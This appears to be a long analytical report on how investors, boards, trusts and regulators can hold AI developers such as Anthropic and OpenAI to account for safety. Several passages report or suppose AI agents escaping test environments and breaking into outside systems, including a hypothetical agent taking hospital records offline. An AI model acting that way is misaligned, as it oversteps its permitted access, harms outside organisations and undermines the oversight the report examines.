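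Investors have given little support to shareholder proposals about AI. Boardroom Alpha names seven that came to a vote in 2025: three at Alphabet and one each at Meta, Amazon, Apple and Lyft. All failed, with support ranging from single digits to the low teens, and those at Amazon and Apple got 10% to 12%. A proposal at Microsoft got more support, about 36%, in December 2024. It asked for a report on how the company obtains data to train its AI.

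Support was lower in the first result of 2026, when only 2.4% of votes at IBM in April backed a proposal for a report on AI bias. The report would have partly covered whether making models fairer could make them less accurate. Because the proposal resembles the politically conservative ones that shareholders at large companies have been rejecting by huge margins, the result is weak evidence of how investors would vote on preventing an accident.

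Seven more proposals were due for a vote at Meta, Walmart and Alphabet between 27 May and 5 June. In one of them, shareholders asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI development and its risks to human rights. Investors managing $1.15 trillion also wanted Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, according to Nolan (2026) in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*.

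Interest in AI proposals barely grew between 2025 and 2026. Seven came to a vote in 2025, and eight were filed for 2026. Boardroom Alpha describes a fourfold increase, from two to eight, but this is misleading because its 2025 figure includes only proposals voted on by 21 May.

Boardroom Alpha published its count before Alphabet and Meta held their shareholder meetings, but outside investors could not have outvoted Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. He owns about 13% of the company, almost entirely through shares with ten votes each. Out of every 100 shares, his 13 carry 130 votes and the other 87 carry one vote each, so he controls 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%. A proposal he opposes would fail with about 40% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it.

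By the same arithmetic, a low total at Meta can understate support among outside investors. If a proposal there gets 12% of the total vote and all shareholders vote, about 30% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control are in favor. At Amazon, where every share has one vote, a 12% result means that roughly 12% of outside investors' votes are in favor. The 2025 proposals at both companies still fell well short of majority support among outside investors.

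### Changes at the SEC

In February 2025, SEC staff made it harder for shareholders to use these votes by giving companies more room to leave proposals off the ballot as matters of ordinary business. A shareholder now has to show that an issue is significant to the particular company, not just to society. OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to argue that AI safety is insignificant to its business, but a bank or retailer that only uses AI might make that argument.

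In November 2025, SEC staff stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to omit shareholder proposals for the proxy season ending in September 2026. Companies had previously asked for the staff's agreement before omitting a proposal. Now a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue, which costs far more than writing a proposal. Omitted proposals don't appear in vote counts, so the 2026 figures may understate how many shareholders tried to raise AI.

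Another change from February 2025 affects the largest fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which own more than 5% of many companies and report those holdings on a short form meant for passive investors. Under the SEC's guidance, an investor can lose access to that form by pressuring management, for example by threatening to vote against directors unless they adopt a particular policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies. They can still vote against Microsoft's directors after an incident, but they now risk losing access to the short form if they warn the board beforehand that they will do so unless it adds a safety condition to executive pay.

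The SEC is also reconsidering how much companies must disclose about pay, and held a public discussion of simpler rules in June 2025. Simpler rules could make reports shorter and easier to read, but they might not require companies to explain how boards set bonuses. Shareholders know about Microsoft's 140% security score only because its proxy statement includes that explanation.

### Tesla's $1 trillion award

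In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a pay award for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. He would receive 12 blocks of shares, each equal to 1% of the company, if Tesla met operational goals and reached market values rising to $8.5 trillion. Tesla has one vote per share, so organized opposition could have won there, unlike at Meta.

ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against the award. Minerva Analytics' *Tesla Trillion* (2025) reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owned just over 1% of Tesla, objected to the award's size, the dilution of other shareholders and the company's dependence on Musk. Officials responsible for public money in New York City, Maryland, Colorado, Nevada and New Mexico signed a letter against the award and asked shareholders to vote out three directors.

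More than 75% of the votes supported Musk's pay award at Tesla, and all three directors kept their seats. *Tesla's vote wasn't about pay* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that support exceeded 70% even without Musk's own shares. Goodwin advised the board committee that developed the award, so his interpretation of the vote deserves more caution than his figures.

Supporters argued that Musk would get no salary or cash bonus and would earn nothing unless shareholders made enormous gains. Florida's public pension manager urged others to vote yes because it considered the award "bold" and tied to performance. Goodwin also argues that the proxy advisers applied standard formulas for mature companies to a business that was inventing new products. Other investors may have feared losing Musk. He had repeatedly threatened to leave, and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that he might.

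Fund managers also came under pressure from their own clients. Schwab Asset Management promised to support the award after some retail investors said they would move their money from brokerages that opposed it. Ann Lipton, a law professor, questioned whether a manager that voted to please certain customers would neglect its duty to the investors in its funds.

Tesla's vote was about how much to pay to keep its chief executive, so a campaign after a deadly accident might do better. But the founder of an AI developer could also threaten to leave, and investors who think the company depends on him would have the same reason to give in. At the same meeting, Tesla shareholders cast more votes for than against a proposal that the company invest in xAI, although many abstained. Musk had wanted the investment for months, and Tesla announced one of about $2 billion early in 2026. The vote was advisory,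 and a board may be more willing to follow such a vote when it already agrees with the result.

### What investors in private companies can demand

An investor in a private company can negotiate for regular financial information, a seat on the board or the right to attend its meetings. Larger investors often get consent rights, which let them block certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank above theirs. They can also pay in stages and require the company to do something before each payment.

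Any of these rights could cover safety. For example, an investor might require OpenAI to report serious incidents within three days, or hold back $1 billion until an outside evaluator has inspected its test environment. These terms are stronger than an advisory vote because the company would breach a contract or lose money by ignoring them. But the investor has to ask for them before paying, and may not want to enforce them if that would lower the value of its own shares.

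OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was the clearest example of investors setting a condition on governance. They invested $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. OpenAI's structure capped investors' profits at the time, and if the company did not restructure within two years, the investment would become debt. Repaying it would have been difficult because OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year.

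SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, added a second deadline in March 2025. It could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of that year. Microsoft also had to consent to the new structure because of its earlier contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, meeting both deadlines. Investors received ordinary shares without the profit cap, though the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors.

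The investors pushing OpenAI toward ordinary ownership had far more success than shareholders who file proposals about AI. Their conditions involved large sums and fixed deadlines, and compliance was easy to check. But OpenAI's leaders also wanted to restructure, so the conditions mainly added urgency. A demand to delay a profitable model would meet more resistance, and the investors making it would give up some of their expected gains.

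Refusing to invest puts pressure on a company only if it can't easily replace the money. In 2024, so many investors wanted to join OpenAI's funding round that the company could ask them not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. It raised another $122 billion in March 2026, and a pension fund that had stayed out over safety concerns would have made almost no difference.

### Did investors punish the 2026 incidents?

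OpenAI's valuation rose 47% between March and November 2026, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, even though the Hugging Face incident became public in July. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) names Coatue and T. Rowe Price among the investors in the first $11 billion of the new round.

OpenAI first sought more, at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then reduced its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the valuation it originally wanted at $1.5 trillion. Nairametrics links the smaller target to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. Neither account mentions a safety condition or attributes the reduction to the incident.

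Investors' later worries were also mainly financial. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). When that news came out, shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell by as much as 10% in a day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

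The incident may have had more effect on OpenAI's plans to go public. In September 2026 Sam Altman called the year an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO and cited the work still needed on safety and alignment. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) says he postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident. But the incident probably wasn't the only reason. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, before the attack, it warned that a listing might "be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company. Financial Express (2026) reports that chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, and that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, which disappointed shareholders.

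Whatever its cause, the delay also postpones the pay disclosures, say-on-pay votes and clawback policy that a listing would bring.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November, despite break-ins by its own models and a prospectus with dozens of pages on risks, including losing control of AI. It sold shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and other awards, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The offering and private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion. The seven founders sold over 23 million of their own shares for about $1.9 billion.

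Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, when US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Within a week they fell to $73.85, 11% below the offer price, and on 3 December they reached a record $122.18 (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). AI stocks were volatile during this period, so these swings are very weak evidence of what investors thought of Anthropic's safety record.

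Anthropic's growth gave investors a clear financial reason to buy its shares, which could outweigh considerable concern about safety. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

OpenAI's 47% rise in valuation, to $1.25 trillion, also doesn't show whether investors penalized it for the attack, because nobody knows what it would have been worth otherwise. Suppose better business prospects alone would have raised the valuation by 60%, to $1.36 trillion, and investors then took off 8% because of the attack. The result would be the same $1.25 trillion, and the attack would have cost shareholders about $110 billion. The 47% rise is equally consistent with no penalty.

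A typical penalty would be much harder to detect. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, the 1.1% average loss that Kamiya and colleagues found after thefts of customers' financial data would be $14 billion, compared with a rise in valuation of almost $400 billion since March. Private valuations are also set by the investors who agreed to buy. They don't reflect the views of those who stayed away because of the incident, who can't bet against the shares as they could on a stock exchange.

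A short delay for safety need not drive down a developer's share price. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose at the end of November although Amodei had delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Investors might have been rewarding caution, but the company was also reporting rapid growth, AI stocks were recovering, and index funds would probably soon have to buy the shares.

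A lower valuation puts the most pressure on a company that still needs to sell shares. Anthropic's newly issued shares brought in about $79 billion before costs, and Amodei said on the day of the listing that the stronger finances only increased the company's "resolve to do the right thing". The money also makes it easier for the company to ignore investors who disagree with it, including those who want more safety. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September but has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It will probably have to raise money again, which would give its investors another chance to attach conditions.

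## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

Two features protect Anthropic's board from investors who would put profit ahead of safety. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), the company can lawfully accept lower profits, and its share classes prevent investors from replacing most of the directors. People who might be harmed in an accident have no comparable power over the board.

### What the law asks of directors

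Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximize its long-term value for shareholders. They can spend money on safety only if they expect it to benefit shareholders eventually. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* instead requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' returns, the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people the company materially affects.

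The statute assigns no weights to these interests. Suppose a PBC could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The board could delay the release because an accident might hurt outsiders, or go ahead because it thinks the money is worth the risk. Either decision satisfies the directors' duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

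An ordinary board could usually delay the model too, by arguing that an accident would eventually cost shareholders more than the delay. The PBC form matters when that argument fails, such as when nearly all the harm would fall on people other than shareholders. It also matters when a company is for sale. Under a 1986 precedent, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, for the first time in a written decision, that PBC directors don't have to do this (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

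The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned the student lender MPower Financing, which was about to fall short of the cash its loan agreements required. A committee of independent directors accepted financing from two existing lenders, whose combined stake could then rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. They conceded that its members were independent and did not dispute how it had weighed the other interests. The court dismissed the suit.

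The ruling makes it easier for an AI developer's board to turn down the highest bidder on safety grounds. But MPower's directors were rescuing a company short of cash, not giving up money for a public purpose, so the court did not have to decide how much a board may give up. It also left open whether it would examine the sale of a PBC more closely if the directors did not qualify for the statute's protection. A board that chose the riskier and more profitable buyer could rely on the same protection.

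Owning shares does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary corporation, so Dario Amodei's stake of roughly $20 billion would not automatically disqualify him from voting on an early release. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who balances the interests badly has not acted in bad faith, so the company can still shield that director from damages. PBC directors still have the duty of oversight that Boeing's shareholders relied on, because the rest of Delaware's corporate law also applies to PBCs.

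### Who can enforce the balance

A hospital attacked by an AI agent can't sue the developer's directors for giving too little weight to the hospital's safety. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in its public benefit. The hospital could still sue the company for its losses under other laws, such as negligence law.

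Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. In a private PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed one, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. When Anthropic listed, the stake needed for such a suit therefore fell, at the offer price, from about $22 billion (2% of its issued shares) to $2 million (about 24,100 shares). OpenAI is still private, so plaintiffs there would need about $25 billion of shares at its latest valuation.

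Many pension funds and some wealthy campaigners could afford a $2 million stake. But Delaware generally allows shareholders to bring a derivative suit only if they owned shares when the disputed conduct took place, so campaigners who buy shares after an accident are usually too late. A plaintiff who qualifies still has to overcome the directors' legal protections.

PBCs must also send shareholders a statement on their public benefit work at least every two years. It must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of the company's success. Anthropic's directors could set a target for containing agents during tests and report every escape. They could also choose an easier target, because the law lets them set the objectives and standards and does not require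 outside certification. A poor result carries no penalty, but it would give shareholders something specific to ask about when the company next sets executive pay.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required board approval and a majority shareholder vote for this, as it does for most other charter changes. Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without publicizing the change. No evidence links the decision to a safety incident. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation, so its leaders have no such public benefit duty.

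A founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote can therefore end the public benefit duty without consulting the people it was meant to help. Anthropic's founders could supply a shareholder majority, but the directors, most of whom are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), would normally have to propose the change first.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights? |
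|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | Up to 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

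General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Class N shares become Class A if their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon and Google could not use their shares against the board but could sell them to someone who might. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a Public Benefit Fund set up by Anthropic holds a further 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the company.

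The trust's single Class T share has no expiry date. The trustees can replace most of the board, but the share has no vote on general matters, so they can't, for example, vote for a shareholder proposal. In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

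Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can normally direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Amodei therefore can't control the company alone the way Mark Zuckerberg can control Meta.

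The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. A founder can give away 98% of her shares and still help decide how to vote the Class F share. That weakens the link between power and financial risk, especially once the founders donate the 80% they pledged.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, the founders' control ends after a further 450 days, when Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors outside the trust's control.

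Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once commonly used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can contest only about a third of the seats each year. Most large US companies have since moved to annual elections. After an accident, Anthropic's shareholders might have to wait up to three years to vote on the director they blame most, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

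### Who can remove the chief executive and set his pay

The board can dismiss Amodei, as at other companies. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* emphasizes that the trust can't do so directly. But the trust can remove the Class T directors and elect replacements who will dismiss him. Four of the board's seven votes are enough. The founders elect the other three directors, so they could keep Amodei on the board after he lost his job as chief executive.

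The compensation committee sets the chief executive's pay, and shareholders have only an advisory vote on it. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, which exempts it from having to keep insiders off certain board committees. Anthropic has not used this exemption for the compensation committee, but it has for the nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. She may influence who joins the board and how it organizes its work, although the trust makes the final choice for its own seats.

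Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan also chairs the compensation committee, so the director who leads decisions on pay should hear about serious safety problems. But he also runs Novartis full time. Unless staff can reach him directly, he will depend on Anthropic's managers to tell him about failures that might reduce their own pay.

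### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, closely examines Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's board majority is much less secure than it appears.

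The 50.1% vote is probably not enough on its own to take away the trust's board seats. In its registration statement, Anthropic separates the trust's power to elect and remove Class T directors from the general matters on which the founders have a majority. Delaware law also gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on a charter amendment that would damage that class's special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could normally veto an amendment that took away its seats. The founders and employees could get around that veto only if the charter or the trust's own rules already contained an override.

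When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details and argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

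*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later analysis of the charter before the IPO, concluded that Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take power away from its holder in the meantime. That doesn't rule out the danger AI Lab Watch described, because the trust's own rules determine who controls the share. If shareholders can rewrite those rules, they can put different people in charge of the share's powers without changing the powers themselves.

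The structure that Anthropic adopted for its IPO adds Class E shares for employees. These carry no economic rights, only votes on "certain limited matters", which the cover of the registration statement does not specify. They may well include changes to the trust. An override that needs both founders and employees would be harder to abuse than one the founders could use alone.

Mowshowitz's reading therefore fits the structure and is plausible, but the cover's description of the classes doesn't confirm it. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangements have their own conditions for amendment, without saying who has to agree. Settling the question would require knowing exactly what Class E votes on, how large a majority it takes and whether the trustees can object.

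### How the structure would work after an accident

Suppose that in 2028 an Anthropic agent escapes from a test and takes a hospital group's patient records offline for three days. The chief executive had approved the test despite a warning from staff. Public shareholders want the board to cut his pay, and the trustees want a new board majority.

The shareholders propose that the compensation committee cancel his unvested share awards. They get 90% of the Class A votes, an extraordinary result, but that is only 44.9% of the total. At least four founders oppose the proposal, so the Class F share votes against it and it fails. (The real difficulty is even greater, because the founders also have votes from their own Class A shares.)

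The result would change if the founders were divided. If three supported the proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, there would be no majority. The Class F votes would then split 90 to 10 like the Class A votes, and the proposal would pass easily. Public shareholders therefore have a reason to lobby individual founders, since they may only need to prevent a majority. Even if the proposal passed, the committee could ignore the result because the vote is advisory.

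Voting against directors is less promising. Public shareholders have no vote on the Class T directors, and the founders can re-elect the others. If the head of the compensation committee holds a Class T seat, public shareholders can't vote against that director.

Shareholders could sue if they owned enough shares at the time of the test. A claim that the board struck a bad balance between profit and safety would probably fail if the directors had considered the warning and had no conflict of interest. A claim that the directors ignored the warning could be stronger, but the shareholders would need evidence that it had reached the board. They could also sell their shares, which might lower the price and make the founders and employees poorer. Neither option lets them cut the chief executive's pay themselves.

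The trustees can also remove all four Class T directors and elect four others without the consent of shareholders or founders. The new majority can dismiss the chief executive, replace the directors on the compensation committee and stop further tests. It can cancel the chief executive's unvested awards if their terms allow it, but it can't take the shares he already owns. Shareholders who wanted a pay cut might get one, but the new majority might also halt a profitable product against their wishes.

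Finding four qualified people takes time, and the trustees would need to agree whether to replace the whole group or only those most responsible. They would probably rely on an outside investigation, because their expertise is mainly in health, security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its governance skills might be enough to judge whether managers concealed a warning, but not whether a test environment was secure.

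The founders could respond by threatening to resign together. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. The employees might be able to do this with a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. Most employees own shares or hope to, so many would have a financial reason to side with the founders if the trust's plan threatened the company's growth. The trustees would be in a stronger position if they published the evidence about the ignored warning before replacing anyone.

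The hospital group has no vote, the trustees do not answer to it, and it can't enforce the directors' duty to balance its interests with those of shareholders. It could claim compensation from Anthropic, but only a court or a regulator could give it any power over how the company tests its next model.

### Anthropic's changes since July 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. The largest change to its governance since then reduced the influence of outside investors. In September, it asked shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. No published source links this change to the break-ins, and the approaching IPO is enough to explain it, since the founders were about to sell shares to investors who might later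 try to outvote them.

Stubbs joined the trust as a trustee in October, and the board had its safety and risk committee by the time Anthropic filed for its IPO that month. Either could improve oversight, but companies preparing to go public often add directors and committees anyway. Anthropic also agreed to let outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. This is closer to a response to the break-ins, because the evaluators might notice a failure that Anthropic's own staff had missed. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

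There is no public sign that the trustees removed a director over the incidents. They may have pressed the board privately, or decided that the failures did not justify a change. Outsiders can't tell which, because the trust does not have to explain a decision to do nothing.

### Insulation and accountability

Anthropic argues that without this structure, investors would push the board toward decisions that are profitable but bad for the public. Lawyers who advised the company wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the aim is to commit it to safety while still letting investors make money. Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial interest in the company so that they could weigh the public's interests independently.

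Anthropic warned investors in a draft filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Amodei wants to delay training a model, shareholders who disagree can't replace him for it. Caskey and Ozel found that workplace injuries were more common at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts, which gives some reason to protect managers from shareholder pressure.

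Insulation has not usually been bad for investors either. Technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes, so the share classes may not have caused the difference. The figures also measure only financial returns, which a company can earn while being careless about people other than its investors.

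The main objection is that leaders nobody can remove may make bad decisions without facing consequences. Fortune (2026) quotes the law professor Jesse Fried on the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could defy its owner, Unilever. Board members "could do whatever they wanted", he said, "and they couldn't easily be removed." During the board's dispute with Unilever, several US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried was concerned about harm to Unilever's shareholders, but people at risk from an AI system could make a similar complaint about trustees who are too timid.

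It is unclear who would correct Anthropic's trustees if they made mistakes. Under the arrangements Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This keeps investors from selecting compliant trustees, but it also leaves the public unable to replace ineffective ones. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust, they provide a check on it, but the trust is supposed to oversee their work.

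Investors sometimes want more safety than management does. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's voting majority let the company do this, but it would also have let a cautious founder resist shareholders who put profit first. Anthropic's structure would likewise protect a decision to rush from investor pressure as well as a decision to wait, unless the trustees were willing to step in.

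Spreading the founders' control among seven people makes the arrangement safer than SpaceX's, where Musk alone can elect the board. But Anthropic's founders have worked together for many years, most of their wealth comes from the same company, and two of them are siblings. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic could make the trust more accountable without giving investors more votes by publishing the exact terms for overruling it in plain language and requiring the trustees to explain, after each serious incident, why they did or didn't replace any directors.

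## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a model's release. But almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, so after a safety incident, the Foundation's board would consist mostly of the directors it was judging.

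### How the Foundation kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with charitable programs in areas such as health care and education. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states.

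The negotiations produced two overlapping sets of commitments in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to the new structure, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that neither side can end without the other's consent.

The California agreement does not mention the Foundation's 26% stake in the company or the shareholders' power to remove directors. Both appear in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which also draws on OpenAI's corporate filings.

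| Power | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Lasts only while the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders | Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in 12 months |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | The SSC | OpenAI has not published the full terms |
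| Approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission | The Foundation's board | It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice |
| Meet OpenAI's leaders regularly | California's attorney general | No explicit right to hear about each safety incident |

The shareholders' removal power would be hard to use. The Foundation's stake probably fell to about 22% in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about 86% of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total. They could remove three of the company's nine directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal might still discourage a director from supporting an expensive delay.

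OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to create most kinds of shares that can vote in board elections. Investors who buy shares in a future listing may therefore have no say in who joins the board. The Foundation could give up its control, but it would have to notify California's attorney general first. He could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. The agreement gives him no veto, so he would probably have to sue to stop the change.

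OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than directors of other public benefit corporations, who may balance safety against profit. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. If a three-month delay would avoid a serious risk but cost shareholders $10 billion, the directors of Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, could weigh that loss against the risk, but OpenAI's could not.

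The agreement counts the SSC's decisions as safety issues but does not otherwise define the term. If the directors treated the number of engineers monitoring tests as a budget question rather than a safety issue, for example, they could take investors' returns into account.

### Whether bad news reaches the committee

The Safety and Security Committee can act on an incident only if someone tells it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The company must also give him the information it regularly gives its directors, and any other safety information it gives them.

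These rights won't help if managers withhold information from the directors too. The California agreement does not require staff to report incidents to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI may have included that duty in the contract between the Foundation and the company, but it has not published that contract.

In the Hugging Face case, even the leaders of incident response had not heard about the agents' message board by 6 July, so the SSC probably hadn't either. Nothing published shows when the SSC first heard about the escapes. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety.

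The attorneys general may not hear about an incident much sooner. Senior company officials must be available to meet with California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. It must also give advance notice of certain changes, such as a sale of the company or a material change to the SSC's authority, but this requirement does not cover an attack by its own agents. The content of the meetings is private, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the escapes before July.

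### What the committee has ordered

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, considers OpenAI compliant with its commitment to let the SSC halt releases.

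Kolter testified under oath, and his account is specific enough to show that the committee does more than receive reports. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Two delays of several months over dangerous capabilities would be much stronger evidence of independence than two delays of a few days over missing paperwork. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked for little.

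His testimony predates the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test rather than after a release. The SSC's authority probably extends to tests, because it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can require safeguards. But to prevent the attack, it would have had to insist on secure test environments in advance or hear about the June warning in time to stop the test. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority in more detail. OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether dangerous tests need the SSC's approval.

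After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused many training runs and tests of its new model, Astra, until they met stricter security requirements. It is not publicly known whether the SSC asked for these pauses. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, presumably with the approval of the SSC, which has the final say on releases.

The committee had to make that decision using OpenAI's outdated Preparedness Framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and the safeguards each level of risk requires. In early September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. That version left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level, to a later update. OpenAI had promised an update in August but classified Astra's hacking ability as critical before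 publishing it. Without a written standard, the SSC had to judge case by case whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, probably relying heavily on evidence from management.

### Directors who would judge themselves

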